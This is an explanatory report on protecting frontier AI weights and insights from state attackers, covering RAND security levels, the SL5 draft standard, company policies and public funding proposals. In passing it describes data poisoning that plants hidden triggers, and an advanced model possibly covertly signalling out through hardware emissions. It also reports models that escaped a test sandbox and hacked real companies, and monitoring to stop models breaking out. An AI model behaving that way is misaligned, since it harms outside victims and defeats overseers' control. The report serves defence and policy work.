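# Can public funding, government partnerships or an international project secure frontier AI against state attackers?

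## What has to be protected, and from whom?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models can write software, answer scientific questions and find security holes in other people's programs, so foreign intelligence services have good reason to want them. Some of those services can mount operations that ordinary companies never plan for. Researchers, officials and the companies disagree about whether and how governments should help defend the models. Much of that disagreement depends on what an attacker would want to take or damage, and how strong the attacker is.

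### Weights, insights and sabotage

A model is stored as a file of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers little by little, using vast amounts of text and other data, until the model's answers improve. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, puts the size of a leading model in the terabytes and cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The most powerful models now take billions of dollars of investment, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

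A thief who copies the file pays none of this. The thief still needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief also needs chips to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750 words. That is almost nothing for one user, but a state that wants a hundred thousand copies working day and night on research or hacking would face a serious bill, so a stolen model is worth most to a country that already has large data centres. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a successful theft could wipe out years of technological lead.

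Attackers can also steal algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, such as a new architecture or a better recipe for choosing training data. These insights let developers get more performance from the same chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up study from RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. While stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, stolen insights help the thief build better models in future, provided that the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could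 have used it to improve every language model it trained from then on.

Insights also leak more easily than terabytes of data, which are hard to move out of a building unnoticed. A valuable idea may fit into a few sentences, and it is recorded in code and documents and known to many employees. Participants in the RAND workshop behind the 2026 study thought some of the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, and they ranked human spying above every other threat.

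An attacker can sabotage a model without stealing a copy of it. The *Threat Model* chapter of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for the highest level of protection, lists a model's inputs among the assets to guard, because an attacker could use them to poison the model or plant a hidden trigger in it. To plant a trigger, the attacker slips chosen documents into the training data. The model then behaves normally until a particular phrase appears, when it does what the attacker wants. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Lohn (2026) cites American research in which 250 documents were enough to plant such a trigger. More crudely, an attacker could destroy a rival's data or halt its training. According to the *Threat Model*, a government that cannot get a powerful model may try to deny it to others instead.

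Both RAND studies focus on theft and mostly leave out sabotage. A company could therefore rate highly on RAND's scale and still need to do much more to protect its training data from poisoning.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most of the vocabulary in this debate comes from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal a model's weights, which it calls attack vectors and sorts into nine categories. Some are familiar, such as exploiting software flaws or tricking an employee out of a password. Others have little to do with computers, such as bribery, extortion, planting a spy as a job candidate, armed break-in and even military takeover. RAND found evidence of real-world use for the vast majority of the 38. One example is a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control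 of the device it is plugged into.

Protection against one category does little against another, since an attacker needs only one complete path to the weights. The experts judged eight of the 38 vectors probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that has only defended against criminals may never have considered those eight.

RAND sorts attackers by the resources behind a single operation. It calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5.

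| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
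| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The $1 billion in the last row understates the strength of the top class. It covers a single operation, which also draws on the state's legal cover, its power to intercept communications, and infrastructure and access built up over decades. A state that already has a stock of unpublished software flaws can use one at little extra cost.

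The classes describe operations, and a single country can run operations of several classes at once. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of targets face OC5 operations. The danger to an AI company therefore depends heavily on how badly some government wants what it has. That can change within months, even if the government's abilities stay the same.

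RAND does not list the members of the top class. Public discussion usually puts the United States, China and Russia there, and often Israel and Britain. The available numbers are rough. RAND cites 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011 and a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. For China, it cites a remark by the FBI director implying more than 175,000 hackers. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* reports a European agency's estimate of around 600,000 for the whole Chinese intelligence and security workforce, which must include many people who do not work on cyber operations. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, less than RAND's ceiling for one OC5 operation.

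The United States belongs on this list as an attacker as well as a target. The best-known example of sabotage by a top-class service is the Stuxnet worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no connection to the internet. Chinese and European AI developers therefore have to plan for American spies. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign service working in secret, but it warns that model weights are much harder to protect where intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil.

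Each attacker class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. RAND defines SL3 as a system that can "likely thwart" criminal syndicates or insiders, and SL4 as one that can likely thwart most standard operations by leading states. Its claim for SL5 is weaker, that the system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions. RAND therefore expects some operations to succeed even at the highest level.

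Repeated attempts increase the risk of a breach. Suppose a defence stops nine operations out of ten. Against ten independent operations of the same strength, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. No one has measured the true figure for any AI company, but a defence that usually works may not keep a secret for long against a patient state.

The measures that RAND lists for each level are also estimates of the minimum needed, not a formal standard or a test that a company can pass. The experts disagreed about the levels near the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the pessimists are right, no amount of money or government help can secure a system against a top-priority attack, and a defender can only delay the attack and make it more expensive.

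In December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the security assessments, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* and similar stories repeated the report. On RAND's definitions, that would mean the companies could roughly withstand a criminal gang but not a routine state operation, let alone a top-priority one. According to ProtoThema, Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment.

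### What attackers have done so far

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although intruders had broken into AI companies in other ways and had read email at Microsoft. This is slightly at odds with RAND's remark in 2024 that one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. RAND was referring to Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both were leaked by people outside the company who had received the model legitimately, so nobody had to break in.

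More incidents came to light in 2026, but none was a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state. In April outsiders gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a worker at an Anthropic contractor, who already had some access to the company's services, guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones. The clues came from a hack of Mercor, a firm that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. The group could use the model but did not obtain its weights, and reportedly asked it for little more than simple websites.

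In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They were doing security testing and meant no harm, but they reached OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Algorithmic insights are stored partly in code. RAND assigns ten people to an OC3 operation, but it drew up its classes before AI could do so much of a hacker's work, so a team of three with a strong model may now be more capable than its size suggests.

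Imitation is much better documented than theft. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese firms of doing this on an industrial scale. China rejected the charge. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. RAND counts distillation among its 38 vectors, but unlike the rest, it works through the ordinary service that customers pay for. A company that kept its weights secure could therefore still lose capabilities this way as long as it sold access to the model.

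DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials believed American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. This testimony is about intent and effort, and does not establish that anyone has taken a model.

The lack of a confirmed case should give little comfort. Thieves copy a file without removing it, so the victim finds nothing missing, and a spy service that has a copy gains by keeping quiet about it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intrusions by the most capable groups typically go undiscovered for years.

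An accident in 2026 showed how easily a break-in can escape notice. Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was meant to be sealed, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor left the models with internet access, and they broke into three real companies. The earliest intrusion happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor the victims knew of it until Anthropic went through its records in the summer (BTPM, *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, 2026). A spy service with long practice at staying hidden would probably be even harder to detect.

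Still, the lack of reported thefts is some evidence that there may have been few, since a state that offered a stolen model to the public would probably reveal the theft. Lohn argues that until recently China had limited reasons to steal American AI. Chinese developers were competing to spread cheap, freely available models that were good enough for most purposes, while their government blocked American AI services and steered firms towards domestic chips.

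Lohn thinks this is changing. The best models now give a real advantage in hacking. Mythos was closed to Chinese users, so a government that wanted to know what it could do had to steal it. The companies also hold lists of thousands of software flaws that their models have found and nobody has yet repaired, which any spy service would want even without the weights. If Lohn is right, the quiet years are weak evidence about the years to come, because fewer states then had a strong reason to try.

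### The routes

Anthropic told the Financial Times that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security and needs government and industry to work together. Proposals for what governments should do differ mainly in who would run the models and who would pay. A government could fund security that companies would not buy on their own. It could go further and form a partnership in which companies keep running their systems while the state supplies standards, intelligence about attackers, staff vetting, or testing. It could concentrate frontier development in one national project under its own leadership or control. Or several governments could sponsor and oversee an international project, either among allies or including rivals.

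## What would protection against a top state attacker require, and how far away is it?

Defending a model against a top state attacker means changing the networks, buildings, chips and staff around it, whoever funds or runs the work. The most detailed public plan is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work in March 2025. About 100 people contribute to the group's technical work, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements list senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not commit their employers.

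Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a partial draft. It focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, because a company that waits until it needs them will be too late. It adds to an existing catalogue of controls from NIST, the American standards agency, and leaves many ordinary measures to later versions. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft relies on expert judgement because nobody has tested a complete system against a real top-priority operation.

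### An isolated network

The Task Force has in mind an AI company whose models do much of its AI research, which makes its best model worth more inside the company than on sale. Such a company would keep its research on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. The network could still cover several sites, including offices in San Francisco. Data on each line between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

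The weight enclaves are inside this network and are the only places where machines may use the protected weights. Training, answering prompts and studying the model's inner workings all happen there. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, so programmers cannot use one to try out new code. Experiments written by AI models run outside the enclaves, on confined machines in the wider network. This lets research move quickly while keeping untested code away from the weights.

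Each enclave must fit into one building, and no network line may join two enclaves directly, so staff would have to carry large files between them on encrypted disks. Some companies are instead linking their sites by network. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, describes how Microsoft joins distant data centres with dedicated fibre to train one model across them. Sites that train together exchange updates constantly, and each update can be as large as the model. The Task Force speculates that sites could synchronise once a day by disk during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but it accepts that training across several sites may prove impossible under its rules.

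### The cap on outbound data

An enclave has to let data out so that users can see the model's answers. The Task Force therefore wants hardware that limits how many bits can leave each second. This limit works even if nobody detects the attacker, because someone who has beaten every other defence still has to send an enormous file out at that restricted rate.

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, would be 8 trillion bits long. Copying it out would take about 9 days at 10 megabits a second and about 2.5 years at 100 kilobits a second. Any spy service can wait nine days, but after two and a half years the model would probably be out of date, and the defenders would have had a long time to spot the leak.

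Text needs much less bandwidth. A token is about four characters, or 32 bits, so the slower link still carries roughly 3,000 tokens a second. If each conversation runs at 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 60 conversations at once. This could be enough for a research group, especially if the enclave sends only results and not the model's intermediate reasoning, as the Task Force suggests, but not for a service with millions of customers. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the Task Force's two leaders, listed whether a company could keep running models for users at all at SL5 as an open problem. A company might have to keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one under lighter protection.

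The estimate is optimistic for the defender in some ways. A thief inside the enclave could first compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, usually with some loss of quality, which would cut the time from 2.5 years to 15 months. A model a tenth of the size would take about three months at one byte per parameter. The Task Force acknowledges that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and the Task Force has not settled on a speed.

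The cap also does not protect small secrets. A 500-word description of a new training method is about 24,000 bits, which would take a quarter of a second to send. An attacker who could read all the ordinary output crossing the slower link would collect nearly 8 billion tokens a month, which might be enough to train an imitation of the model through distillation.

### Buildings, chips and staff

The United States keeps its most sensitive intelligence in rooms called SCIFs, which must meet the rules in a directive known as ICD 705. The Task Force would apply some of these rules wherever staff can reach the protected network, including offices. Walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken barrier that also muffles speech. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.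 They may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

Computers also leak information through faint radio signals and changes in the power they draw, and a listener with good equipment can sometimes reconstruct data from these. The rooms therefore need radio shielding and separate power conditioning, measures the US government groups under the name TEMPEST. Racks that hold the weights need their own shielded enclosures, which weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The Task Force warns that an advanced model might deliberately vary the hardware's emissions to send messages out. Unlike the rules for an ordinary SCIF, the Task Force's rules require enclave traffic leaving the secure area to run through hardened, alarmed conduit even when it is encrypted.

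How much of ICD 705 a company needs to follow depends on which threats it wants to guard against. Protecting weights and encryption keys from theft may require fewer of the rules than also preventing sabotage and the theft of insights.

Inside the building, the weights are most exposed while a machine is using them. AI models run on accelerators, specialised chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors. Each accelerator sits in a server, its host, whose ordinary processor and operating system normally control it. An intruder who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. The Task Force wants accelerators that do not trust their hosts:

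1. The weights reach the accelerator in encrypted form.
2. The accelerator blocks the host from its memory and only then decrypts them.
3. It does the calculation, running only signed code.
4. It encrypts the results before it lets the host back in.

Data would also stay encrypted as it travels between accelerators. Each chip would carry an identity key installed at the factory, which it could use to prove to a remote computer that it is genuine and running approved software. The chip would also detect physical tampering and might respond by erasing its secrets.

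Some of this is on sale today as confidential computing, hardware that protects data while a processor works on it. However, the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area inside the host's processor, and commercial products are not guaranteed to withstand physical attack. Today's chips also have no defence against an attacker who runs permitted operations in a sequence that leaks the weights. One remedy is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Another is to join operations into larger blocks that the company has checked.

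Guo and Tomlinson describe other weaknesses in accelerators. If a chip does not clear its memory properly after a job, the next customer may find remnants of the previous customer's data. Researchers have also shown that an attack called Rowhammer, which corrupts memory cells by repeatedly accessing a neighbouring row, can badly reduce a model's accuracy. An attacker could use it to sabotage a model without stealing anything.

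None of this hardware helps if someone with access works for a foreign intelligence service. The Task Force would sort every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at the bottom to custody of the weights at the top. Everyone would complete a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire used for US security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators would also interview candidates and their references. The company would repeat its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Obligations would also increase with sensitivity, from reporting foreign contacts at level 3 to restrictions at level 5 that continue after the person leaves.

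Only level 5 staff could enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them a level 5 custodian, would have to approve operations on the weights. The two-person rule partly makes up for weak vetting, since a spy can no longer act alone. It fails if an intelligence service recruits both people, or if the second approves whatever the first asks for.

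### What comes in from outside

Even an isolated company buys chips and collects data. An attacker who alters a chip at the factory can build in a backdoor that bypasses every later defence. The Task Force asks companies to keep an inventory of suppliers, extend security terms to subcontractors, and inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, a company would test a sample to confirm that the security features work. This is likely to expose a fault that affects every chip, but the sample is much less likely to include a single chip that an intelligence service has altered.

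The hardware market makes protection harder. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the rush for AI hardware has created a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from an American think tank, notes that the small number of vendors gives buyers less leverage. A company that wants a chip designed differently also has to persuade the maker before the design is final, years before delivery.

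Incoming data would go first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors would look for poisoned training documents and prompts or code meant to manipulate a model, and people would review what the detectors flagged. The Task Force admits that the best current detectors are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a hidden trigger, so a filter that catches most hostile material may still let an attack succeed. An air gap does not keep out poisoned data, because the company deliberately brings the data across it.

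### What is missing or in dispute

The Task Force lists its uncertainties. It says government might have a role in some and treats others as problems for chipmakers or researchers.

| Gap | Present position | Role for government that the Task Force raises |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Private checks may be too weak for this class of attacker | May be necessary, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers |
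| Long-distance links | Nobody knows whether two commercial encryption devices in series are enough | Devices certified by the National Security Agency (NSA), for government and its contractors, may be preferable |
| Certification of buildings | The company's own security chief would approve them | Official accreditation might give more assurance; the question is open |
| Trustworthy components | Inspection and lists of approved makers | The government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some parts, but is open only to its contractors |
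| Accelerators | No guarantee that suitable chips will arrive in time | None named; companies must work with chipmakers early |
| Detection of hostile data | An unsolved research problem | None named; it needs research breakthroughs |

The case for government involvement is clearest in staff vetting. A company may consult only the sources that the law opens to private employers, and it cannot ask an intelligence agency what it knows about an applicant. More money would not change that. State laws limit how closely a company may watch its staff, and the Task Force names rules in California and Illinois as possible obstacles. Companies also have no agreed way to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

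Self-certification is a different kind of weak point, because the security chief who approves a building works for the company that needs it open. An outside inspector, from government or elsewhere, would be freer to refuse approval.

Progress on accelerators and data screening depends more on engineering and research, which outside funding could speed up. Proposals for a national research sprint target gaps like these. Even so, the requirement in the last row may go unmet for a long time. If nobody learns to detect poisoned data reliably, a company could meet every other requirement and still train a sabotaged model.

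### Why insights are harder to protect

Even if every part of the SL5 design worked and the weights were safe in their enclaves, researchers would still leave work each day knowing the company's methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's earlier framework to cover these methods. They consulted 20 experts, half of whom met in May 2025, and identified 44 attack vectors, compared with 38 in the earlier study of weights.

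Most of the vectors are the same for both, but six are new: getting staff to reveal secrets in conversation, exploiting former employees, watching from outside the building, surveillance inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model leaks insights.

RAND describes four properties that determine how exposed an insight is. Simple ideas leak more easily than complicated ones. More people can leak an idea if many engineers need it for their work. The medium also matters, because a spy can copy a document but has to persuade a person to talk. Rivals can also infer some insights from a product's behaviour. For example, once a company sells a model that visibly reasons step by step, rivals know that the approach works.

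RAND found that an idea's importance has little to do with its size, so a bandwidth cap cannot reliably protect the most valuable ideas. For example, the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, is simple enough to explain in a conversation.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. RAND sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), one for each of the same five classes of attacker. These levels add to the protections for weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

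| Level | How the company divides knowledge | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No special division | Intrusion detection, and monitoring software on important machines |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Encrypted disks, exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names and their own confidentiality agreements | Monitoring for insider threats, no personal devices or removable drives |
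| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, with enforcement deep in the operating system | Soundproof and shielded rooms, strict travel rules, documents with planted differences that reveal who leaked them |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

At ISL4, research is divided into compartments so that a foreign service that places an employee in the company should get one area of research at most. But AI tools, such as a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase, may accidentally show users material from compartments they are not allowed to enter. For ISL4, RAND therefore rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside systems.

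The experts agreed on the basic measures and on the danger from insiders, but disagreed about the expensive measures. Those from intelligence agencies mostly thought shielded and soundproof rooms were essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Both sides largely accepted that measures that slow research offer real protection but have serious drawbacks, and they differed over whether protecting a given insight justified them. The scheme is based on the opinions of 20 people, so it cannot settle that question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some ISL4 and ISL5 measures may not be achievable without government help.

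Insights lose value over time, which helps the defender. Some give an advantage for only weeks before a rival finds the same thing or a better method replaces it. A company could therefore guard a few ideas closely for a limited time and give the rest ordinary protection. RAND thinks it could be reasonable to aim for level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if the company judges that spies are more likely to go after the weights. But a company may not recognise its most important idea until many people know it.

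### How far the companies have to go

The companies' policies describe much lighter protection than the Task Force's draft does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, lists the company's main security measures. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access and keeps detailed logs. It screens staff, limits the rate at which authorised users can access unreleased models, and blocks outgoing connections from running models by default. It hires outsiders to attack its defences.

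Several of these measures are milder versions of SL5 ideas. The framework doesn't include an air gap, shielded buildings or accelerators that block access from their hosts, and it doesn't specify what class of attacker the measures should stop. OpenAI cites certification under ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two widely used standards for business security. FAI surveyed both and concluded that the common standards were not designed for AI training. The certificates are evidence of an orderly security programme, but they provide little evidence of whether it could stop a foreign intelligence service.

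A second policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, links safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach the "High" threshold, and also during development for those that reach "Critical". When the current version appeared in 2025, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models.

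The omission became pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. OpenAI also began to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

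OpenAI took these steps mainly to stop a model from breaking out. The Task Force expects defences against escaping models and against spies to overlap substantially. Blocking outgoing connections, for example, hinders both. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning will not detect an engineer who has taken a bribe.

Anthropic has been more explicit about attackers. Under its 2025 policy, the company judged its ASL-3 security standard, the third step on its own scale, by how well it protected model weights from thieves who did not work for a state. The standard already did not cover highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025, according to the policy history in Anthropic (2026), the company narrowed it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and anyone whom a state had compromised.

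Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026 to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the company now argues some costly safeguards make sense only if competitors adopt them too. A company that acted alone might fall behind, which Anthropic thinks would be bad for safety. These safeguards include the ones needed to reach RAND's higher security levels.

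Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 measures, extends them to insiders, and recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry. He objects that if safety requires SL4, then by Anthropic's own account a company that does less is not safe enough. Anthropic could reply that one well-defended company does not make the industry safe. SL4 is meant to protect against standard state operations, which are one class below the top. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still puts the industry recommendations in a separate chapter.

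A 2026 incident gives some idea of current practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or entered the core network, so the most important barriers held. But Anthropic had not itself detected contractors who were much less capable than a state.

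Outside estimates roughly agree on how secure the companies are. In May 2025 Thiergart judged that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 measures and some well behind. The later Financial Times report put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. These estimates are too rough to show whether security improved in between, because the first is one expert's impression, the second comes from two unnamed people, and neither rests on a published test. Attackers have also become stronger, since anyone can now use AI to find software flaws, so staying at the same level may have required better security. Neither estimate puts any company at SL4, the lower of the two levels meant for state attackers.

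A better measurement would need an agreed standard to measure against, and none exists. Guo and Tomlinson found that AI data centres lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices of their own. They compared these centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has guidance, and looked for threats that the guidance does not cover.

Firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine before its operating system loads, is one of the most serious problems. Most servers contain a small management controller that lets administrators restart and reconfigure them remotely. Guo and Tomlinson report that researchers have found several weaknesses in these controllers, some of which give an attacker full remote access. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. FAI warns that an attacker who controls the management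 network could spread from one machine across a cluster.

The scale of the largest data centres also makes them harder to protect. Their hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, so signs of sabotage could easily pass for ordinary faults. To recover from failures, companies regularly save the state of a model during training. FAI points out that each of these checkpoints is also a portable copy of the model, which existing standards do not protect well enough. Traffic between accelerators may also be too heavy for the usual inspection tools to keep up with.

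The NIST draft recommends continuous identity checks on every user and device, extensive logging, confidential computing and human approval for critical actions. It also suggests limiting the data rate at the gateways of high-security centres, much like the cap on an SL5 enclave. But the data centre it describes has a gateway that takes requests from outside customers, which an air gap would rule out. NIST's advice could make commercial data centres considerably safer without bringing them to SL5. The draft also covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and staff to separate NIST work, so the final version will not be a complete standard for companies to build to.

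## Why would companies not pay for it, and what could public money buy?

A company that built to the SL5 draft would slow its own researchers, wait years for special hardware and turn away people it wanted to hire, to prevent a theft it might never notice. Sella Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not bring companies to that level and that the US government should organise and fund much of the work. Nevo, who helped write RAND's 2024 study of model weights, published the essay in 2025 with the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute made a similar case to the White House the same year.

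### Who bears the loss

Part of the argument is that security breaches have externalities, costs that fall on people other than the company deciding how much to spend on security. Nevo points out that if a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, lists harm to competing firms as another externality.

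Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a $5 billion security programme lowers the chance that someone steals a company's model by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that a theft would cost the company $20 billion and society as a whole $200 billion, including the company's loss.

| Invented figures | Company | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| Value of a 10-point lower chance | $2 billion | $20 billion |
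| Cost of the programme | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Net result | $3 billion loss | $15 billion gain |

The company has no financial reason to run the programme. A grant of a little over $3 billion would change that, as would a legal duty to run it or damages large enough to raise the company's own loss from a theft above $50 billion. The threat of damages would probably do little to make the company guard against spies, since nobody can sue over an undiscovered theft.

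The result depends heavily on the 10-point reduction in the chance of theft. If the programme lowered that chance by only 2 points, it would cost $5 billion and give society $4 billion in safety, so it would not be worth the money. The most pessimistic of RAND's experts would expect an even smaller reduction against a top-priority operation.

When three companies hold models of similar strength, a spy service that finds one well guarded can try the others. So even if one company greatly reduces its own risk of theft, the chance that a foreign state gets such a model may hardly change.

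Competition also discourages security that would otherwise pay for itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP) told the White House that American developers are in a race, and that any developer that invested enough to stop China's best hacking groups would risk falling behind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the programme cost only $1 billion and left the company $1 billion better off overall. If the work delayed its next model and a rival that skipped the programme took $3 billion of its business, the company would instead be $2 billion worse off. If both companies ran the programme at the same time, neither would lose customers to the other and each would be $1 billion better off, so both might welcome a rule requiring them to do it. A grant that covered only the $1 billion cost would not persuade either to go first, because the first to act would still lose more business than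 it gained from better security.

Nevo cites the companies' policies of the time as evidence. Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI named no concrete security measures or benchmarks even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic later made the race argument itself when it rewrote its policy in 2026. Its statement is useful evidence of how a company reasons, although any company that would rather not pay for security has a motive to blame its rivals.

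Companies still have reasons to protect their property. Jeffrey Ladish, who now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, is a former member of Anthropic's security team. In his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), he said that the team had grown in two years from two part-timers to a few dozen people. He guessed that commercial incentives might lead companies to reach SL3, and a few to reach SL4, but not SL5. The late-2026 estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic fit this guess.

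### Nevo's sprint

Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year effort, coordinated from the White House, that would involve the Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Science Foundation. Apart from new buildings, it would cover six kinds of work.

| Area | What the government would do |
|---|---|
| Software | Give companies the NSA's techniques for auditing code. Fund DARPA, the military research agency, to rewrite insecure programs automatically and to make formal verification usable by non-specialists |
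| Hardware | License or release protective technology that agencies have kept to themselves. Run laboratories that attack AI chips, and fund better designs until they are close to commercial use |
| Supply chains | Trace parts from factory to data centre, including shipping routes. Consider lists of trusted suppliers and a stockpile of critical parts, like the national oil reserve |
| Staff | Develop screening for sensitive jobs, with changes to employment law where necessary, and possibly protect key employees |
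| Testing | Have the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months |
| Counterintelligence | Collect intelligence on threats to AI companies, warn them, and speed up clearances so that their staff can read the warnings |

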